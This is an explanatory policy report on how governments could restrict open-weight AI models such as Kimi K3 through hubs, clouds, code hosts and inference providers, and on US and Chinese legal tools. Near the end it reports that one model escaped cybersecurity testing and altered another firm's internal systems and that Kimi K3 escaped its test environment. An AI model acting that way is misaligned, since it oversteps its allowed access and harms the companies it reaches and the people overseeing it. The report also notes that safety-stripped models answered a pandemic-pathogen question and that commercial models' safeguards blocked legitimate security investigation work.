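# Controlling the spread of AI models through clouds, model hubs and code hosts

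## How an open-weight model reaches its users

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the answers, so they can log every request, turn away a customer, or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that power with the first download. Governments that want to limit the spread of such a model therefore look to the intermediaries between developer and user: the sites that store the files, the sites that host the software, and the clouds that rent out the machines. Each can grant or refuse access to part of what a user needs.

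### Weights and what it takes to run them

To write text, a language model converts the user's input into numbers, combines them with its weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the weights, which are then stored as ordinary files, so anyone who copies the files has copied the model.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a large example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a release), lists 2.8 trillion weights, stored at about four bits each. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). To run the model, a user needs those files, a program called an inference engine that loads them and does the arithmetic, and a machine with enough memory. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one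 token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all 2.8 trillion available. That requires a data-centre server, but the user does not need any contact with Moonshot.

An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Users can run and retrain such a model but can't rebuild it from scratch, and its licence may impose conditions, as K3's does.

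### Kimi K3 from developer to user

Moonshot (月之暗面) announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered it only as a service for the first eleven days, so the model was in practice closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, by which time American officials were accusing the company of training K3 on a rival's output and suggesting ways to restrict Chinese models. In its release-day statement, *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot invited everyone to download the model and deploy it for internal research or in products for the public.

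Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a New York company. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, describes the company's model hub as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models. Before the release, a placeholder page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026) showed a countdown, and 1,821 users signed up to be emailed when the weights appeared. A hub's operator can see the network address behind each download and, if the publisher requires a login, the account, but not what anyone does with the files afterwards.

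A model hub can restrict access to a model partly or completely. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the case of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from a far-right message board and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. Three days later, the hub's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to leave it up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the page's built-in chat window and one-click deployment, which would have kept out people with little technical skill. The staff eventually blocked the model completely, though Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case and no law compelled it to act. Gorwa and Veale see such hubs as a possible "regulatory access point" for governments.

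Blocking a model at one address leaves copies available at others. K3's model card also links to ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba runs in China, beyond the direct reach of an American order. Anyone who has the files can also upload them elsewhere, creating a copy called a mirror. Users also publish derivative models, made by retraining a model on new data, merging it with another, or compressing it to fit smaller machines. In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a summary of the autumn edition by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

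Derivatives also make it harder to say which country a model comes from. The financial news site 华尔街见闻, citing the summer edition, reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters released by American organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were retrained, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. Anyone writing a rule against "Chinese models" would have to decide whether it covers these.

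The software that runs a model is distributed separately from its weights. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, both of which Moonshot's documentation lists for K3, are hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. A code host can see who holds an account and who contributes, and it can take down a project or close accounts in a given country. A model with a new architecture may not run until somebody writes support for it, so missing software can delay the use of a model whose weights are widely available. Amazon's cloud provides a small example. *AWS Deployment Reference* (ramiroez, 2026), a page by an employee, reports that in August the service for importing customers' own models into Amazon's managed catalogue accepted only a fixed list of architectures, and none of the newest Chinese flagships was on it. The page attributes this to the models' architecture, not their size.

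Few users will ever load K3 themselves. The rest will use an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and charges for the answers. Willison found seven providers selling K3 on release day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Vercel's *Kimi K3* lists sixteen providers on a similar service, including Moonshot itself, the American firms Fireworks and Together AI, Alibaba Cloud, and Bedrock, Amazon's managed catalogue. Inference providers can see more of how the model is used than any other intermediary, because the customer's questions and the model's answers pass through their machines. They can refuse to serve a customer, a country or a kind of request, or decline to offer the model at all. Some give up part of this visibility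 by promising to keep no record after they send the answer.

One provider's refusal to host a model, however, does little to limit access to it. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* explains that the company's gateway automatically sends requests to another provider when one fails. The feature is meant for outages, but it would work equally well if a single provider dropped K3.

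The licence, however, restricts the biggest providers. Willison quotes a clause that requires any firm selling access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over twelve months. The biggest providers therefore cannot lawfully serve K3 using only the public files. They also need a contract with a company in Beijing, and a government could forbid that contract without restricting the files.

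Large clouds sell K3 at two levels. At the managed level, the customer pays for the model's answers and doesn't run any machines. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft handles the customer's identity, purchasing and billing, while Fireworks runs the model (TechNode, 2026). Microsoft warns buyers in its catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, that their data will leave its systems. Microsoft therefore knows who the customers are, while Fireworks sees what they ask. Databricks, a data-management company, hosts K3 itself, at first only in the United States. American customers of these firms use a Chinese model without sending anything to China, and a block on Moonshot's own website and app would not affect them.

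At the lower level, the customer rents bare computing power and installs the model. Amazon has published instructions for doing this with K3, which HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, reposted as *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*. The cloud provider knows the customer's name, the type and number of machines and the bill, but it does not ordinarily look at what runs on them. It can refuse to rent, but to refuse K3 in particular, it would need the customer to disclose what it was running or some way of inspecting the work. A model may also be available at one level but not the other. In February, Amazon added six Chinese models to its managed catalogue, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). In mid-August the catalogue still lacked the newest generation, though customers could run all of those models on rented machines.

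A company with its own servers needs an intermediary only once, for the download. Hugging Face itself ran a model this way in July, while investigating a break-in by OpenAI's models. The safeguards on commercial American models had blocked the attack logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, no outside provider could block the work. A person at home can do the same with a small or heavily compressed model, but will more likely use K3 through Moonshot's app or one of the providers.

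Other firms play a smaller part in distribution. Payment companies can stop processing subscriptions, which hurts a paid service but doesn't affect free downloads. App stores can remove the Kimi app. Internet providers can block a site's address for their subscribers, though they generally see only which site a subscriber visits and how much data moves, not which file is downloaded.

### The scale of distribution

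Hugging Face now holds more than three million public models, 凤凰网 reports, and users created about two million new repositories (models, datasets and small applications together) in the first ten months of 2026. At the end of July, though, 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. That 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories. In a count Hugging Face (2026) published in March, the 200 most popular models drew 49.6% of downloads.

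Chinese models took 41% of the hub's downloads in the year to February 2026, the largest share of any country. The news aggregator daily.dev, in *China is winning the open source AI race*, puts the American share at 36.5%. Delangue was still using the 41% figure in August. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted only popular new models, and The Decoder, in *China wins the open model race*, reports the shares on that measure as 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. In the download data that *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

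Alibaba claims more than three billion Qwen downloads in six months, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The same article cites Hugging Face figures for 2026 of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but these aren't directly comparable with Alibaba's figure because they are one hub's counts and Alibaba's is a company's total for itself.

These figures do not count users. Automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, which inflates the totals, especially for small models. A provider that downloads K3 once may serve thousands of customers, so the totals understate the use of large models. Models under one billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, and models over 100 billion only 1%. For a model of K3's size, hub downloads are therefore a poor measure of reach, and the providers' customer lists would be a much better one. Downloads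 are also hard to attribute. Hugging Face credits independent developers with 39% of downloads in 2025, but many of them were repackaging a company's model. That figure and the national shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be parts of a single breakdown.

### Rules on users and rules on intermediaries

A government can forbid people to run a model, or it can forbid companies to supply it. The two rules differ mostly in enforcement. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and a person who runs a downloaded model offline emits no signal an inspector could detect, so a rule on users relies on conscience, chance discovery and fear of the penalty.

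A rule on intermediaries would apply to few companies. The sixteen providers on Vercel's list, a couple of hubs and the main code host account for a good part of the ways to reach K3. They are easy to find because they advertise the models they carry. They have revenue, bank accounts and government contracts to lose, and staff whom a court can summon. Many already check identities and bill by customer, so they have the means to refuse someone. The weak point is jurisdiction, because Alibaba Cloud is on Vercel's list and ModelScope is on Moonshot's model card, and the US government has much less power over either than over Microsoft.

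### Three aims

People who argue about such rules often have different goals in mind, and evidence that bears on one goal may be irrelevant to another.

Some people want to stop all access to a model. This is the hardest standard to meet, because a copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original, so the effort fails if even one person able to use the model keeps a copy. The best chance of success comes before the weights are published. For K3, that was the eleven days after 16 July, and the decision whether to publish was Moonshot's.

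Others want only to reduce the number of users. A leak makes their restriction less effective but does not defeat it. Their success depends on how many companies drop the model once their usual cloud stops offering it, and how many look for it elsewhere. Delangue's first offer to Kilcher had this aim, since anyone determined could still have downloaded GPT-4chan. Mirrors of a banned model show that the ban did not stop all access, but they are almost no evidence of whether it reduced use. Likewise, a steep fall in ordinary business use does not show that a small, determined group went without the model.

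The third goal is delay. A government might want a few months to test a model or repair software that the model could attack. Leading open models already trail closed ones with similar scores by two to five months, according to 凤凰网, and Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months. Any further delay would add to this lag.

A delay would also permanently shrink the audience for many models, because interest fades fast. Hugging Face puts the average period of active engagement with a new open model at about six weeks. K3 had longer, about fourteen weeks from the release of its weights until those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was on Hugging Face by 5 November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If a rule had held K3 back for three months, it would have come out only shortly before its successor.

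## The legal and informal tools governments use on intermediaries

The United States has no general ban on hosting, selling or downloading Chinese open-weight models. A purchasing law keeps one developer's models out of defence work, and an export blacklist includes another developer. Officials have drafted several other restrictions, dropped them, and begun to discuss them again. Congress wrote most of the underlying laws for goods, chips or telecoms equipment, so some of the tools do not cover model files. China can act earlier by regulating the developers themselves, and it proposed rules for this in October 2026.

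### Export controls on weights

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain items abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended such controls to model weights for the first time, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that dealt mainly with chips. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the controls covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers could not send these weights to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in a group of close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and supply chains. Much of the burden would therefore have fallen on cloud providers.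 For example, an American developer that wanted to serve its model from a data centre in India would have needed a cloud there that met all of these conditions.

The rule exempted open-weight models, so Hugging Face could have kept serving American open models to users in Beijing. A licence requirement can keep secret weights from crossing a border, but not once the developer has published them.

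In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, which the Commerce Department's export bureau called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Jenner & Block advised companies not to read the repeal as a general loosening of export controls, and the department has since used export law in narrower ways. In June 2026 it imposed controls on the American developer Anthropic, whose models then went offline (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026). In November it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, which could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from the usual six months to a year or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

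The January 2025 rule was meant to stop American model weights from leaving the country. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model, and policymakers in Washington began to turn their attention to Chinese weights coming in, a problem export law is poorly suited to address.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Suppliers must get the licence before sending a listed organisation any goods, software or technology that American export rules cover, and the department can refuse it.

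Listing a Chinese AI lab under American export rules restricts what others send to the lab, so it does not cover a user in Ohio who downloads the lab's weights from a hub in New York. The rules also generally exclude software that anyone can already obtain freely, so the published weights would mostly fall outside them even if someone were sending them to the lab. Nor does a listing, by itself, forbid Americans to buy from the lab or pay it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* therefore overstates the law when it says that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", though it may be right about how cautious companies would behave.

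Zhipu, a Chinese developer that also trades as Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that Zhipu is listed and that the weights of its newest model are publicly available. Hugging Face, an American company, openly used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to analyse the July break-in.

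A listing matters more when a company has to send something to the developer. An American engineer who sends a listed firm unpublished code, or a supplier who ships it servers, needs a licence. A listing could therefore affect the separate agreement that Moonshot requires of K3's largest providers. Paying Moonshot under the agreement would not be an export, but helping its engineers tune K3 for an American data centre could easily involve one. If the department listed Moonshot, a large cloud would have a legal reason to avoid the company, while a small company running the downloaded files would have almost none.

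Treasury sanctions are stronger. When the Treasury blocks a foreign company, Americans generally may not deal with it at all, which would rule out such an agreement. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese firms' copying of American models amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

So far the threat has not led to a listing of the best-known open-weight developers. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3 appeared, the mood changed enough that Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought new listings seemed certain. By mid-October the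 department still had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the alleged copying, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The diplomatic concerns that stopped the June listings presumably still apply, since officials already had the names and the panel's approval.

### Supply-chain rules

Other powers cover the technology Americans buy and use. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and from updating the copies already there.

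This fits a Chinese model much better than the Entity List does, because it covers transactions such as acquiring and using foreign technology. Axios reports that in the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules inside the administration that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models, but officials who wanted to protect innovation stopped them before they took effect.

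A rule of this kind could bind every American intermediary at once. It could require a hub to stop distributing a model's files, a cloud to remove the model from its catalogue, and an inference provider to stop running it for customers. It could also apply to companies that build the model into their own products. The government would still have to decide how to treat American derivatives of Chinese models.

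### The draft order on hosting

The White House also considered an executive order in 2025 that would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. It would have applied to clouds and inference providers, and perhaps to hubs, if "hosting" included storing a model's files as well as running it. Officials dropped the order that year, along with other efforts. In August 2026, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* still listed it among the tools available to the government.

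The two conditions would have worked differently. A provider that accepts liability can estimate the likely cost of a breach, then buy insurance, charge more, or leave the market. Guaranteeing security honestly is harder. A provider can promise that customers' data will stay on American servers and that its own systems are sound, but it can't promise that the weights contain no hidden behaviour, because it did not train them and usually has no access to the training data. The House Homeland Security Committee itself found that Chinese models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, requiring a strict guarantee would have been close to a ban for any company that took its promises seriously.

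The order would also have applied unevenly to the two levels at which clouds sell models. A cloud could give a guarantee for the models in its managed catalogue, but hardly for whatever customers install on rented machines. If the order had covered rented machines, clouds would have had to answer for activity they cannot see, or start monitoring it. Otherwise, some customers would have moved from the managed service to rented machines, and the Chinese models would have kept running in the same data centres.

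### Security advisories

An advisory is a published warning from a government agency. It isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores one may have trouble justifying that decision to customers, insurers and investigators if something goes wrong. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber director considered an advisory on the threats from Chinese AI labs. According to an Axios source, it would in practice have discouraged American companies from using the labs' technology. It was dropped along with the other efforts that year.

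On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on a different subject. They accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water utilities, lists the firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described which American model each firm had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

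Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reports that the agencies' stated purpose was to raise awareness of campaigns against American AI developers. The advisory is a warning to the makers of the copied models. It recommends no action for the clouds and hubs that carry the Chinese models, but it affects them indirectly. Before September, a cloud's lawyers could treat the accusation against Moonshot as a dispute between competitors. Now three security agencies have made the same accusation in writing against most of the leading Chinese developers of open models.

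### Purchasing bans

The government can also refuse to buy. This is the only method Congress has written into law against a developer of open-weight models, and it raises fewer legal problems than the others because the government is choosing its own suppliers.

In December 2025, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. Section 1532 required the Secretary of Defense to remove DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices within 30 days. The section's text, in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*), covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, or by a company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. The secretary may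 waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and evaluation, for counter-terrorism and similar operations, and for mission-critical work. The act also bars the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

Contractors face the same prohibition, but only in work they do under a contract with the department. A cloud provider that sells to the Pentagon must therefore keep DeepSeek out of its defence work, but can still offer the model to a bank or a games studio.

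The secretary decides whether to exclude AI from the other Chinese developers. Section 1532 told the secretary to consider issuing guidance against AI from any company that is based in China or another "covered nation", is under such a country's unmitigated influence, or appears on certain government lists, if the secretary finds it a risk to national security. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all fall within these categories. Guidance against a company's AI automatically bars contractors from using it in defence work. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's summary of the act, confirms that excluding and removing the named AI was mandatory, while the secretary only had to consider issuing the guidance.

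Section 1532 does not mention derivative models. If an American company retrains a DeepSeek model, the new version is arguably not AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and it is not obviously a "successor" either. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would add a further purchasing ban, with a definition of derivative models. Any such definition has to establish whether compressing a model counts the same as retraining it, whether a merger of a Chinese and an American model counts as Chinese, and whether the ban follows a model through several generations of copies. Enforcing the ban would then require tracing those copies. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, so a contractor might breach the ban without knowing it.

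Section 1635 of the same bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would regulate suppliers' conduct much more than section 1532. The Pentagon could not buy information technology from any company that sells that technology, or has staff, in China or another country of concern unless the company first signed an agreement. The company would have to tell the Pentagon about security flaws in the products it buys before telling anyone else, and could not give Chinese companies early notice of them. This would cover most large American clouds. Section 1635 does not concern open weights, but the same method could make a cloud choose between selling to the Pentagon and hosting K3 for anyone at all, which section 1532 would not do.

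The bill is not yet law. The Senate committee approved it on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December lawmakers were still considering chip controls for the final text (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). H.R. 10670, a separate House bill for a purchasing ban, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

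### Dropped in 2025, revived in 2026

Axios reported that the Entity List additions, the 2025 advisory, the hosting order and the supply-chain rules all failed because officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them. Some of those officials have since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and those who put national security first have gained influence. The release of K3 in July 2026 gave them a much stronger Chinese model to cite. Axios relied on unnamed sources for this account, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions. Later public statements, especially Bessent's, at least confirm that a listing was again under discussion.

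The stated grounds had also shifted from security to copying. The hosting order and the advisory of 2025 were about what a Chinese model might do to the American company running it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he said that using distillation to make smaller, more efficient models was legitimate but covertly copying proprietary American technology was not. This distinction lets the administration punish Moonshot while still supporting open models in general. It also points towards measures against companies, such as listings and sanctions, which do little about weights that are already public.

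People close to the discussions disagree about who wants restrictions. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An Axios source said that every three to five months those labs or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Brockman spoke only for himself, and Sacks has long argued against rules that favour the largest labs, so neither statement is conclusive.

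Another source told Axios that Washington would not need a formal ban. The source described a "slower and more durable" approach of purchasing rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Events since July fit this description better than they fit predictions of a ban.

Much of the pressure has come from Congress. In April 2026 the two House committees opened an investigation into why American companies were adopting Chinese models. They sent document requests to Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool, and received briefings from them. Anysphere is the closest of the three to an intermediary, because programmers reach AI models through its product, while Airbnb and DoorDash are customers. A document request does not order anyone to stop using a model, but it takes up lawyers' time and puts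 the company's name in a public report about Chinese influence. The committees published their findings on 20 November. Their recommendations appear under five headings, none of them a ban: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies.

In August, the White House left released open models out of its framework for advanced AI, which states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them. The framework therefore sets no expectations for hubs, clouds or inference providers. Developers may voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the document. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen",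 and that limits on Chinese models were the subject of separate negotiations over access and procurement. Two experts saw a drawback in the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption might give Chinese companies an unintended boost.

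The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the government a power based on danger instead of nationality. The Commerce Department could restrict a frontier model in an emergency if it found that the model's development, deployment or internal use presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Since the bill covers deployment, the department might be able to use it on a company that runs someone else's model. The power would do little about copies already on private machines.

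### China's control at the source

China's government has authority over the country's developers, so it can stop a model before anyone abroad has the weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that Beijing could block any release by legal or other means. He inferred that officials had not seen the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source and also called for security and controllability, and Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because the state already monitors Chinese networks closely and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. He thought it entirely possible that the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests eventually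 would.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. Comments closed on 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation of the draft from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The rules would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. They would also restrict the export of AI agents above a set level of performance and ban it for agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Chip design and the high-speed links that connect large computing clusters would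 be covered too.

China's draft catalogue covers large models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, have more than two trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the second threshold. The Biden administration chose the same training threshold in January 2025, but its rule controlled closed weights and exempted published ones. The Chinese draft would cover the transfer of weights but not access to a closed service, so foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

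Open releases would get an automatic licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Formally, this would change little for a developer that wants to publish, but it would give officials notice of each major release and a procedure they could later tighten.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained rights to open-source their models and license them overseas. The account had an interest in calming foreign customers, and neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. Moonshot was not one of the two, yet the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, were on Hugging Face, an American hub, by 5 November, before the comment period on the draft had ended. Moonshot may have registered in the intervening two weeks, or the government may not yet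 have been enforcing the procedure.

These controls apply to future releases. If Beijing changed its mind about K3, it could order Moonshot to withdraw the files and ModelScope to delete them, but it would have no more power over the copies in New York than Washington has over those in China. Beijing could more easily control Moonshot's agreements with large providers. ChinaTechNews expects that the draft could add requirements for licensing a model abroad or deploying it on foreign servers, so Moonshot might need Beijing's approval to sign with an American cloud provider.

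## The case for control through intermediaries

Most people who use an open-weight model get it by the easiest route. A few companies provide that route, and they obey the law where they do business, so a rule that applies to them covers most use of the model. Some copies will escape, but the rule still works if its purpose is to keep the model out of ordinary use.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a version of this argument in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He thinks that banning open models in general would be "a terrible idea", but he objects to the White House leaving them out of its safety reviews. He wants developers to assess and reduce the risks of every highly capable model, open or closed, and the government to ban any model that fails. He argues that mandatory reviews would be ineffective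 without the ban.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from testing because of a business decision about how to distribute it. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to researchers he cites, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

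### Testing the premises

The premise about convenience is plausible for ordinary companies. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive a dangerous model underground and make it "as unattractive (if not unavailable) to ordinary companies and users" as money laundering or stolen credit cards. A bank's engineers would probably not run an outlawed model even if they could find the files in a minute, because the bank's lawyers and auditors would object. A hobbyist has no auditor to object, so the premise holds there only if the next route to the model is noticeably harder than the one the government has closed. K3 has sixteen providers, so a rule would have to bind all the American ones at once.

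Few companies supply large models today, partly because customers have no reason to look beyond the best-known suppliers. A ban would send some of those customers to suppliers it did not cover, and new suppliers might open to serve them. The argument therefore depends on the number of suppliers staying small after the ban takes effect. The number is more likely to stay small for K3, which needs data-centre servers, than for a model that runs on a laptop, because a laptop user needs only a copy of the files. This helps MacCarthy's case, since larger models are often more capable and so more likely to fail a safety assessment.

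MacCarthy names Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as services that an American ban can reach, and they would very likely obey a clear order. But they can block a banned model only if they recognise it. A hub can compare new uploads with the original files, though it would have more trouble recognising a version that somebody had retrained, merged and renamed. Clouds would face the same difficulty with rented machines as they would under the draft hosting order.

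How much leaks matter depends on how the harm arises. If a model writes insecure code, the damage grows roughly with the number of companies using it, so a rule that halves use prevents about half the damage. But if one person with the model could cause a catastrophe, the rule has to stop that person. MacCarthy's most alarming example is of the second kind. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

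Someone with that aim will not be put off by a model being illegal or disreputable. MacCarthy replies that such people depend on the same companies as everyone else, because they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on a big cloud's servers. That is a reasonable description of a person with little money who wants a very large model after a ban, but not of someone who downloaded the files before the ban, needs only a small model, or uses a hub in China.

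### The comparison with guns

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, objects that a ban would stop legitimate American companies while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments around the world have banned guns anyway and made the public much safer. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, knowing some people will break the law.

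He gives no figures for the gains from gun bans, but the comparison does support the modest point that a law can be worth having even though some people evade it. The comparison fits model weights less well when it comes to enforcement. Someone has to manufacture each new gun, and a gun that the police seize is gone. But anyone with a hidden copy of a model's files can make any number of others at almost no cost. The machines needed to run a large model are more like guns, since they are expensive physical objects that only some people own.

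Copyright is a closer match because it also concerns files that anyone can copy. How much failure is acceptable, though, depends on the purpose. A film studio can tolerate some piracy as long as most viewers pay, but a government trying to keep instructions for causing a pandemic from a handful of people cannot accept the same rate of failure.

MacCarthy also answers the complaint that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. He writes that people can do much the same to closed models by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers, and that the risk of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is a fair defence of safeguards, but a model tested only with its safeguards in place could pass, appear on every American hub, and become dangerous after a little retraining. To decide what a hub may carry, assessors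 would need to test what the model can do once the safeguards are gone.

### Offshore hosting and an agreement with China

MacCarthy concedes that his plan has a gap, because American law cannot easily reach facilities, AI companies and customers outside the United States. He regards this, more than the openness of the weights, as the real enforcement problem. His solution is international cooperation, above all with China. The American and Chinese governments already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres, and he thinks they could do the same on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI.

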